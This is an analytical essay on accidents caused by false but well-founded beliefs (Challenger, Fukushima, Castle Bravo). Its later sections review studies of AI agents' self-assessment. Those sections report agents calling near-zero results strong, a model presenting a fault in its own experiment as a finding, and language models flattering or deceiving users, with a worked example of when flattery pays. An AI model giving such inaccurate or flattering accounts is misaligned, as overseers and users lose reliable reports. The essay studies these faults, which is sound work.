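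Suppose a plant has a billion combinations of small faults that would each cause a disaster, and each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of occurring this year. The chance that at least one occurs is about 63 percent, even though no engineer would worry about any particular one. When Perrow called some accidents "normal", he meant that they were inevitable, not common, and he thought only a minority of accidents fit the description.

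| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Several ordinary faults combine | A well-founded belief is false |
| Most likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Chance of the same accident recurring | Very low | High until someone corrects the belief |
| What engineers can learn | Little about the parts involved | That a theory or a test was wrong |

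The Comet, an early British jetliner, shows how an epistemic accident can recur. After one fell into the sea in January 1954, investigators couldn't determine that stress around its windows had cracked the fuselage. A second Comet crashed from the same cause three months later.

Downer argues that epistemic accidents must exist, however one interprets Aloha, because some accidents come from false beliefs and even the best-supported beliefs are uncertain. This doesn't strictly follow, because every accident so far could have come from a poorly supported belief. But engineers rely on so many well-supported beliefs that it would be surprising if none of the false ones had ever caused an accident.

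The Castle Bravo nuclear test is probably a clearer example than Aloha. On March 1, 1954, American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. About 40 percent of the lithium in its fuel was lithium-6, which produces tritium when it absorbs a neutron. The tritium fuses with deuterium and releases energy. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers treated as almost inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium and neutrons raised the yield to about two and a half times what the designers expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

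The physicist Harold Agnew later said that the designers had missed the reaction entirely. They had no earlier failures to learn from, because the United States had never exploded a bomb with this fuel. Still, they could have discovered the reaction in a laboratory by measuring how lithium-7 responds to fast neutrons, if it had occurred to them that it mattered.

*On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) describes a case in which someone caught such a mistake in time. In the 1990s a German company modified a common soil bacterium to turn crop waste into alcohol. Early safety tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon added the bacterium to soil containing living organisms, wheat plants died within two weeks. How close this came to a disaster is disputed, and the lead researcher withdrew her claim that regulators had approved field trials. But the Oregon team found the danger by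 running a test that didn't rely on the assumption that sterile soil was an adequate substitute for living soil. Downer is right that no procedure will catch every false belief, but that doesn't mean any particular false belief was impossible to catch.

### Warnings inside the organisation

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through one of the joints. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any one flight. Working engineers put the risk at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300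 years and expected to lose only one.

The shuttle's record until then could hardly settle the disagreement, because both estimates made 24 safe flights likely. The chance was 79 percent if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, and close to 100 percent if the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two was about 39 percent at the engineers' figure and less than one in a million at the managers'. As with the 2007 trading losses, a bad estimate explains the outcome much better than bad luck.

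Before the accident, NASA had evidence that the O-rings weren't working as designed. Hot gas had damaged them on several flights, and the designers had expected no damage at all. After one O-ring eroded a third of the way through, officials said the seal still had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that this misused the term. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry without damage, the builders have made a mistake, even if the bridge is still standing.

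The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the people who made these decisions were mostly following the rules. When engineers first found damage, they analysed it and concluded that the joint still had enough safety margin. They then treated such damage as acceptable, and when worse damage appeared, they repeated the process. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each shuttle that returned safely seemed to support the latest judgment, although an unsafe joint would usually have survived too.

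The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA officials challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The discussion had focused on flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear link to temperature because damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The link became much clearer when the commission that investigated the disaster included the undamaged flights. All four launches with joints at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been less than a 0.5% chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest.

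Downer thinks Vaughan's evidence also supports another interpretation, that a complex machine departs from predictions in so many ways that the engineers couldn't have known in advance which differences were dangerous. This is persuasive about the early flights, when O-ring damage was one of many oddities, but much less so about the final night, when engineers identified the part that might fail and the conditions that made failure more likely.

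The disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on March 11, 2011, also followed years of inaction. A tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the site, which stood 10 metres above the sea and had defences designed for less than 6. The water disabled most of the emergency power supply, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, said the wave had exceeded all expectations. But in 2008 its own staff had used a government earthquake assessment to calculate that waves could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Another calculation, based on a tsunami in 869, gave about 9 metres. Managers doubted the assumptions and asked for more research instead of raising the defences. They reported the figures to the regulator four days before the tsunami.

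Downer suggests that Fukushima was at least partly an epistemic accident. The flood defences reflected the best seismology available when TEPCO built the plant, and regulators used the same earthquake assumptions to check them. But he acknowledges that by 2011 the design had arguably fallen behind the science. The excuse that nobody could have known is therefore more plausible for the original designers than for the managers who saw the 2008 calculations.

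### Which mistake each case involved

One of the three ways to miss a catastrophe is to give too little weight to a possibility that people had considered, and Challenger is the clearest example. TEPCO's managers made the same mistake after 2008. The original designers of TEPCO's Fukushima plant had instead used a model that ruled out an earthquake large enough to cause the tsunami that flooded the plant.

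Aloha also involved both mistakes. Boeing's designers knew about small cracks at rivet holes, but their model of crack growth excluded the sudden joining of cracks that probably destroyed the fuselage. The airline and the FAA knew that the old joints were cracking and gave this too little weight. At Castle Bravo, the calculation left out the lithium-7 reaction, and if Agnew was right, the designers had never thought of it. Of the four disasters, only Castle Bravo comes close to an unknown unknown, and even there the designers knew that most of the lithium in their bomb was lithium-7.

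People at different times, or in different parts of an organisation, can make different mistakes about the same danger, and those mistakes need different remedies. Better physics might have helped the Castle Bravo designers, but NASA's managers mainly needed to take their engineers more seriously.

### Looking back from the accident

The British sociologist Barry Turner argued in the 1970s that disasters are failures of foresight. He studied official inquiries, including the one into the 1966 collapse of a coal tip onto a school in Aberfan, Wales, and found that people had repeatedly ignored or misread warnings. He described an incubation period in which events that conflict with accepted beliefs build up unnoticed. On this view, organisations could in principle prevent disasters by recognising the signs, though Turner knew this was hard.

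Turner thought that simplified beliefs hid warnings from people. Downer replies that before an accident there may be nothing to distinguish a warning from the many other irregularities in a working system, because an observation becomes a warning only when someone learns what it means. Mechanics could look at a row of tiny cracks without knowing that they might join.

Inquiries can't easily settle this disagreement because they study only failures. Suppose worried engineers write memos before 90 percent of disasters, but also in 30 percent of the years when nothing goes wrong. An investigator who reads only the files on disasters will find memos in almost all of them and may conclude that managers ignored an obvious sign. But if the chance of a disaster is one in 1,000 each year, the chance in a year with a memo is still only about 0.3 percent. Managers might still be wise to act on the memo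 if the precaution is cheap, but they would not be foolish to doubt that a disaster was coming. To judge how clear a sign was, investigators need to know how often it was a false alarm. At Thiokol, the undamaged flights provided this comparison, but nobody has collected similar data for most warnings.

Comparing a disaster with a similar case that ended well can show whether a safer choice was possible. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi was, and it shut down safely even though a wave of about 13 metres struck it. Its owner had considered historical tsunamis when planning the plant and had built it almost 15 metres above the sea. So a more cautious choice was possible in Japan at about the time TEPCO was building Fukushima Daiichi. The comparison isn't perfect, because the coast near Onagawa had a worse history of tsunamis, which gave its owner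 more reason to worry.

Hindsight can also make an outcome seem more predictable than it was. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had supposedly ended. Even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the ending, they judged it more likely than the others did. Investigators reading old files also know the outcome, and trying to ignore it may not remove the bias.

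Documents written before an accident offer some protection against hindsight, because nobody can alter them to fit the outcome. TEPCO's 2008 calculations and Boeing's instructions to inspect the joints show what people had considered and when. But investigators choose which documents to emphasise after they know what happened, and the physical evidence may be incomplete. Searchers never recovered the Aloha plane's missing piece of fuselage, so the NTSB had to use the rest of the plane and its history to infer where the failure began. Downer mentions an alternative theory of how the fuselage broke up.

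An organisation that ignored a warning has an interest in calling the result an epistemic accident and claiming that nobody could have understood the warning. Downer foresees this problem and admits that he has no simple way to tell blameless accidents from the others. He also accepts that many accidents, perhaps most, result from avoidable organisational errors. Inquiries can therefore show that reasonable people have overlooked serious dangers, but not how often this happens.

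### How airliners became reliable

The safety of airliners is surprising if engineers can't know whether their tests leave out something important. Nobody died in a commercial passenger jet accident in 2017 (Clearfield and Tilcsik, 2018, *Why flying is safer than ever*). Perrow had placed large aircraft alongside nuclear plants among the systems most prone to normal accidents.

Downer tries to explain this in his book *Rational Accidents* (2024), which argues that tests and models alone can't achieve or demonstrate the near-perfect reliability that some technologies need. In his 2019 chapter, he attributes the safety of jetliners to long service with very similar designs and careful investigation of crashes. Over tens of millions of flights, accidents have exposed false beliefs, and because manufacturers change their designs slowly, the lessons from old planes still apply to new ones. For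 example, they were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials because they would have lost the benefit of decades of experience with how aluminium cracks.

In response to the Aloha accident, the FAA ordered airlines to modify older planes once they reached a certain age or number of flights, instead of waiting for inspectors to find a problem. It later required manufacturers of new designs to show, with full-scale fatigue tests, that widespread cracking wouldn't occur within the planned service life. Engineers also rethought metal fatigue and tear straps.

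Clearfield and Tilcsik instead credit a smart approach to management and design. The two explanations overlap, since learning from accidents partly depends on good management. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators improved many things over the same decades, so the safety record can't show how much each contributed.

Keeping a design stable doesn't remove every source of novelty, because the oldest planes in a fleet are always older than any plane of their type has been before. The Aloha 737 was one of the longest-serving in the world. Lessons can also fail to carry over. Downer wrote in 2010 that no accident like Aloha's had happened since, but in 2002 a China Airlines Boeing 747 broke up over the Taiwan Strait after cracks spread from scratches beneath an old repair. The FAA describes these as multi-site cracks, like Aloha's, although they began differently.

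The aviation industry can also learn from failures that almost happened. Downer's *Book Review* (2017) discusses Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, a study of how the industry does this. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines technician noticed two cracks in the skin of a Boeing 727 while working nearby. They were part of a 20-inch crack that had formed as smaller ones joined between rivet holes, and engineers could learn from it without a fatal accident.

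Nuclear meltdowns are much harder to learn about this way. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 million flights without a particular failure would show that its chance is below about one in 10 million per flight. To show that a reactor's yearly chance of a meltdown is below one in a million, operators would need three million reactor-years without one. The world's roughly 440 reactors would take about 6,800 years to accumulate that many, and their designs would have to stay similar throughout. Near misses can reveal dangers sooner, but only those that produce a visible sign before they cause a disaster.

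A group of insurers could learn from the first bankruptcy among them, provided they all faced the same mechanism and somebody worked out what it was. If a technology's first failure were a disaster for everyone, no other firms would be left to learn from it.

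## Tests of self-assessment in AI systems

When the first failure would be a disaster for everyone, an agent has to catch its mistake before acting on it. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore has argued that any truly intelligent machine would do so. His 2014 paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* discusses a familiar story in which programmers tell a powerful machine to make people happy, and it decides to put everyone on a drip of the brain chemical dopamine and carries on even when people beg it to stop.

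Loosemore thinks this story contradicts itself. The machine is supposed to know that its concepts are approximate and that its reasoning can go wrong. If it concludes that people will be happy in a state they are desperate to avoid, it has strong evidence of a mistake. A machine that ignored such evidence here would presumably ignore it elsewhere, and would make too many mistakes to become a threat.

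Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* gives the usual reply to arguments of this kind. The intelligence that worries people is skill at predicting the world and choosing actions that achieve a goal, whatever the goal is. A machine can understand exactly what its programmers meant without having any reason to do it. If its goal is to raise people's dopamine levels, their protests are evidence that they dislike the plan, but not that it will fail.

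Separating a mistaken model from a mistaken goal resolves part of this dispute. If the machine wants people to be happy in the ordinary sense but believes that dopamine levels measure happiness, its model is mistaken, and Loosemore is right that a competent machine would treat the protests as evidence against that model. If the machine just wants high dopamine levels, it has made no mistake by its own standards, and checking its reasoning more carefully would lead it back to the same plan. Loosemore can answer that sensible engineers wouldn't give a machine such a crude goal, but that answer relies on the engineers' judgment rather than on anything the machine's intelligence guarantees.

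Even when a system's model is mistaken, Loosemore's argument works best if the evidence of error is as obvious as a crowd of protesters. The home insurer's actuaries could admit that their reasoning is fallible and still not know which of their conclusions is wrong. So a lot depends on how well a capable system can tell its good conclusions from its bad ones, which researchers can measure when they know the right answers.

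### Predicting success at a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models 100 programming tasks drawn at random from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The tasks require changes to 107 lines of code in about four files on average. Each model wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code) for each task, and separate agents running on the same model estimated the chance that the patch would succeed.

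Before the work began, the estimating agent could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run anything. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, either judging whether it was correct or looking for bugs first. It never saw the results of the tests that decided whether the patch succeeded. The table gives the average estimates as percentages.

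| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35 | 22 | 27 |
| Estimate before starting | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| Halfway through | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| Ordinary review of the finished patch | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| Review that looked for bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |

Gemini solved 22 percent of the tasks, but after reviewing its patches it estimated a 77 percent chance of success on average. Across all models and methods, large errors were more common on failed tasks than on solved ones. Of the estimates for failed tasks, 62 percent were 70 percent or higher, while only 11 percent of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30 percent.

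The models grew less confident as they worked, but this apparent self-doubt was almost useless for predicting failure, because the drop was about as large on tasks they went on to solve as on tasks they failed. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). Halfway through, its average estimate was within 10 points of its true success rate, but its individual estimates were barely better than chance at separating good patches from bad ones.

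Kaddour and colleagues measure how well a model's estimates separate solved tasks from failed ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen solved task had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. The three models scored 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 before starting, and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 after an ordinary review, even though they could then see the finished patch. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be chance, but all three models did worse after the review.

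One explanation is that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one task, an agent had to add support for a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. It first estimated a 45 percent chance of success, because the patch depended on knowing the setting's exact name in another program. The reviewer thought the patch looked sensible and raised the estimate to 82 percent, but the patch failed. Such a review isn't what Gelman and Shalizi call a severe test, because bad patches pass it nearly as often as good ones.

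Asking the reviewer to look for bugs made the review more severe in some cases. In one task, a one-line fix failed after the ordinary reviewer had given it an 85 percent chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs had given it a 25 percent chance, having found that a later step would still leave the new field out of the program's output.

Looking for bugs reduced every model's overconfidence by between 13 and 15 percentage points, at a little over twice the cost. But it lowered GPT's estimates for good and bad patches almost equally, by 11 and 12 points. A statistical correction fitted to GPT's past results would have improved its calibration much more than the search did. Because GPT's estimates differed little between good and bad patches, the correction would have moved them all fairly close to its long-run success rate of 35 percent. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on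 bad patches than on good ones, which suggests that the search found real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant.

Asking several models didn't help much either, because they were usually wrong when they agreed. Before starting, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of those predictions were right. When asked to look for bugs, they agreed on 44 percent of the tasks and were right on 38 percent of those.

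These results are from models that have since been replaced, and the gap will probably shrink as models improve, whether or not they get better at judging themselves. An agent that predicts a 77 percent chance of success on every task will look perfectly calibrated once it solves 77 percent of them, even if it cannot predict which ones it will fail.

The scoring can also miss serious flaws, because it counts any patch that passes the tests as a success, even one that opens a security hole nobody tested for. An agent that confidently approved such a patch would get credit for good judgment.

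### Longer research projects

A coding task in that experiment took up to about 15 minutes. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested agents for up to 24 hours on five research problems from recent award-winning machine learning papers. The agents received each paper's data, scoring code and existing methods for comparison, but not its new method, and had to invent a method better than the existing ones.

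An agent running on GPT-5 beat the existing methods in one of 15 runs. In that run it also beat the method in the original paper, so the failures weren't due only to a lack of ability. Garikaparthi and colleagues read the records of more than 35 runs, including some with other agents, and found that overconfidence in weak ideas was a recurring fault. In one run, an agent wrote that results "should improve substantially" when its score was near zero. It later described its system as being in a strong state, though its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. It hadn't run basic checks before making either statement.

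Another agent came closer to catching its mistake. The model training it was running had crashed, and the log file had stopped growing at 12:57 p.m. The agent checked the file at least six times that evening and even remarked that the timestamp was stuck. But the program was using more memory than before, so the agent decided that the computer was probably just delaying the output, and kept waiting. It explained away evidence it had already noticed, as NASA officials did with the eroded O-rings.

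The agents also considered surprisingly few approaches. On one problem, more than 20 runs produced methods with different names that all followed the same recipe. This resembles Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives, except that here the researchers could compare the agents' ideas with a better one that already existed. However, thinking of the right approach was not the agents' main difficulty, since those given a hint describing the original paper's idea still mostly failed, either because they couldn't get it to work well or because they ran out of time.

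The evidence on overconfidence here comes from examples picked from transcripts. The agents didn't state probabilities, so nobody can calculate how overconfident they were, and a cheerful remark in a work log may not be a considered forecast. The examples do add detail about how an agent can go on believing in a failing project for hours.

More recent models still make mistakes of this kind. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when they were caused by a fault in its own experiment.

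*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a second round a month later, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Asking the models to check their own work might not reveal the problems, because a model may judge its work by the same standards it used to produce it. An analyst who thinks a cluttered chart is good won't find the problem by checking it again.

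A model might also favour its own work. Kaddour and colleagues tested for this on a small scale, with 25 patches per comparison. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74 percent chance of being correct and Gemini's 51 percent. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91 percent against 72 percent for its own. GPT had solved more of the 100 tasks, so both models may have rated its patches higher because they were better. Both models were overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own, which suggests that favouritism is not the main cause of the overconfidence.

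### Reading a model's internal state

Asking a model about its answer may not reveal all the information the model contains. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them through many layers of calculation before producing each word. Researchers can train a simple classifier to predict from these activations whether the model's answer is right.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) did this for four small models on ten sets of questions. They found that the activations at the answer itself are more informative than those at the end of the sentence, which many earlier studies had used. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", for example, the activations at "Hartford" are more informative than those at "city".

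They compared the classifier with a method from a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, which shows the model its own answer and asks whether the answer is true. The scores use the same scale as the coding study. For the model Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, the classifier scored 0.85 and asking the model scored 0.74. On sentences designed to expose gender stereotypes, the classifier scored 0.92, while asking the model did worse than guessing.

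The classifier could also pick out correct answers that the model rarely gave. The researchers had a model answer each question 30 times and let the classifier choose among the answers. For some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over its normal answers.

People had to train the classifier on thousands of answers that they had already marked right or wrong, so its results don't show that the truth was already in the model and only had to be read out. When Orgad and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another, it seldom did better than a much simpler method based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words. The exceptions were mostly pairs of sets that needed similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall. A classifier trained on trivia therefore can't be relied on to catch errors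 in a safety assessment.

Constant errors are also harder to detect than erratic ones, as in Cohen's colour-vision test. Classifiers using a model's activations were fairly good at identifying questions on which the model gave many different answers, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90. For questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer, they scored only 0.59 to 0.67.

Agolli, who argued that an agent may be right to resist its own self-assessment, cites several other studies of what models contain and what they can report. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer predict whether it will change that answer after receiving contrary advice. The model changes its answer readily below a certain level of confidence and becomes sharply more resistant above it. By contrast, another team found that the confidence models express in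 words doesn't guide their decisions about when to decline to answer, even when wrong answers carry heavy penalties.

Jack Lindsey tested introspection more directly by inserting the pattern for a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model about its own state. The most capable models succeeded about 20 percent of the time under the best conditions, so models have limited access to their own workings.

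Agolli points out that these studies track whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound. Suppose a model predicts every year that the home insurer will stay solvent, and a classifier learns which predictions were correct from 50 years without a catastrophe. Every prediction was correct, so the classifier learns to approve it, although the reasoning left out the mechanism that could ruin the firm. To learn to spot this omission, the classifier would need examples of reasoning that somebody had already marked as unsound.

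### Misbehaviour as a mistaken model

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why some faults in language models survive training. These faults include agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing facts, and deceiving people. The theory attributes them to mistaken models of the world rather than accidents of training. It uses the Berk-Nash framework, which also explained why the buyer never learned that a higher price attracts better cars.

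Suppose an assistant can't distinguish approval from accuracy. It agrees with a mistaken user, the user approves, and the assistant takes the approval as a sign that agreeing was right. The more it agrees, the more evidence of this kind it collects.

An agent's behaviour may also keep changing, so Xu and colleagues use a broader idea called Berk-Nash rationalizability, which Esponda and Pouzo developed. It works by elimination:

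1. List all the actions the agent could take.
2. Consider every mixture of those actions, and find the beliefs that would best fit the results of each mixture.
3. Remove any action that isn't the best choice under any of those beliefs.
4. Repeat with the remaining actions until there is nothing left to remove.

If the agent learns roughly as a Bayesian would and chooses the best action given its beliefs, its long-run actions will be among those that remain. Xu and colleagues conclude that a system is guaranteed to be safe only if all the remaining actions are acceptable.

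Xu and colleagues tested the theory on six models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families, and mapped how behaviour changed under different rewards. They report that the maps match the theory's predictions, with small regions of safe behaviour surrounded by large regions of stable misbehaviour. They also say the results rule out the standard assumption that the models respond optimally to an accurate picture of the world.

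If we reject that assumption, several other explanations remain. A sharp boundary between good and bad behaviour doesn't require a mistaken model, so where the boundary lies matters more than whether it exists. Suppose wrongly agreeing with a user earns one point if the user doesn't notice and incurs a penalty if the user does, which happens 20 percent of the time. Correcting the user always earns half a point. An agent that understands all this perfectly will flatter users while the penalty is below 1.5 points and switch to correcting them once it is higher.

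The theory also predicts behaviour that keeps switching back and forth. This would be better evidence, because an agent with an accurate and settled model has no reason to keep switching. But an agent without any model of the world would switch too if it dropped whatever behaviour was last penalised.

The most obvious rival explanation to a mistaken model is a mistaken goal. If human raters reward flattery during training, a system can learn to flatter people while representing both the facts and the raters accurately, like Bensinger's genie, which knows but doesn't care. A system that confuses approval with accuracy could flatter the same users, so behaviour alone may not distinguish the two. Classifiers that read activations might help if they could show whether the system represents a user's claim as false while agreeing with it. The theory is a plausible account of how a fault could last,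 but the experiments don't establish that mistaken models are the cause.

The right remedy depends on which of these explanations is correct. Xu and colleagues recommend designing systems so that they can't hold the beliefs that would justify unsafe behaviour. This wouldn't help a system with a mistaken goal. It also has a drawback when the diagnosis is right, because a system that can't represent a belief can't learn it if it turns out to be true.

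Proving a system safe in this way would also require a lot of knowledge. To work out which beliefs fit best, the analyst has to compare them with how the world really responds to each action. For the home insurer, the analyst would already have to know about the missing mechanism to describe those responses correctly.
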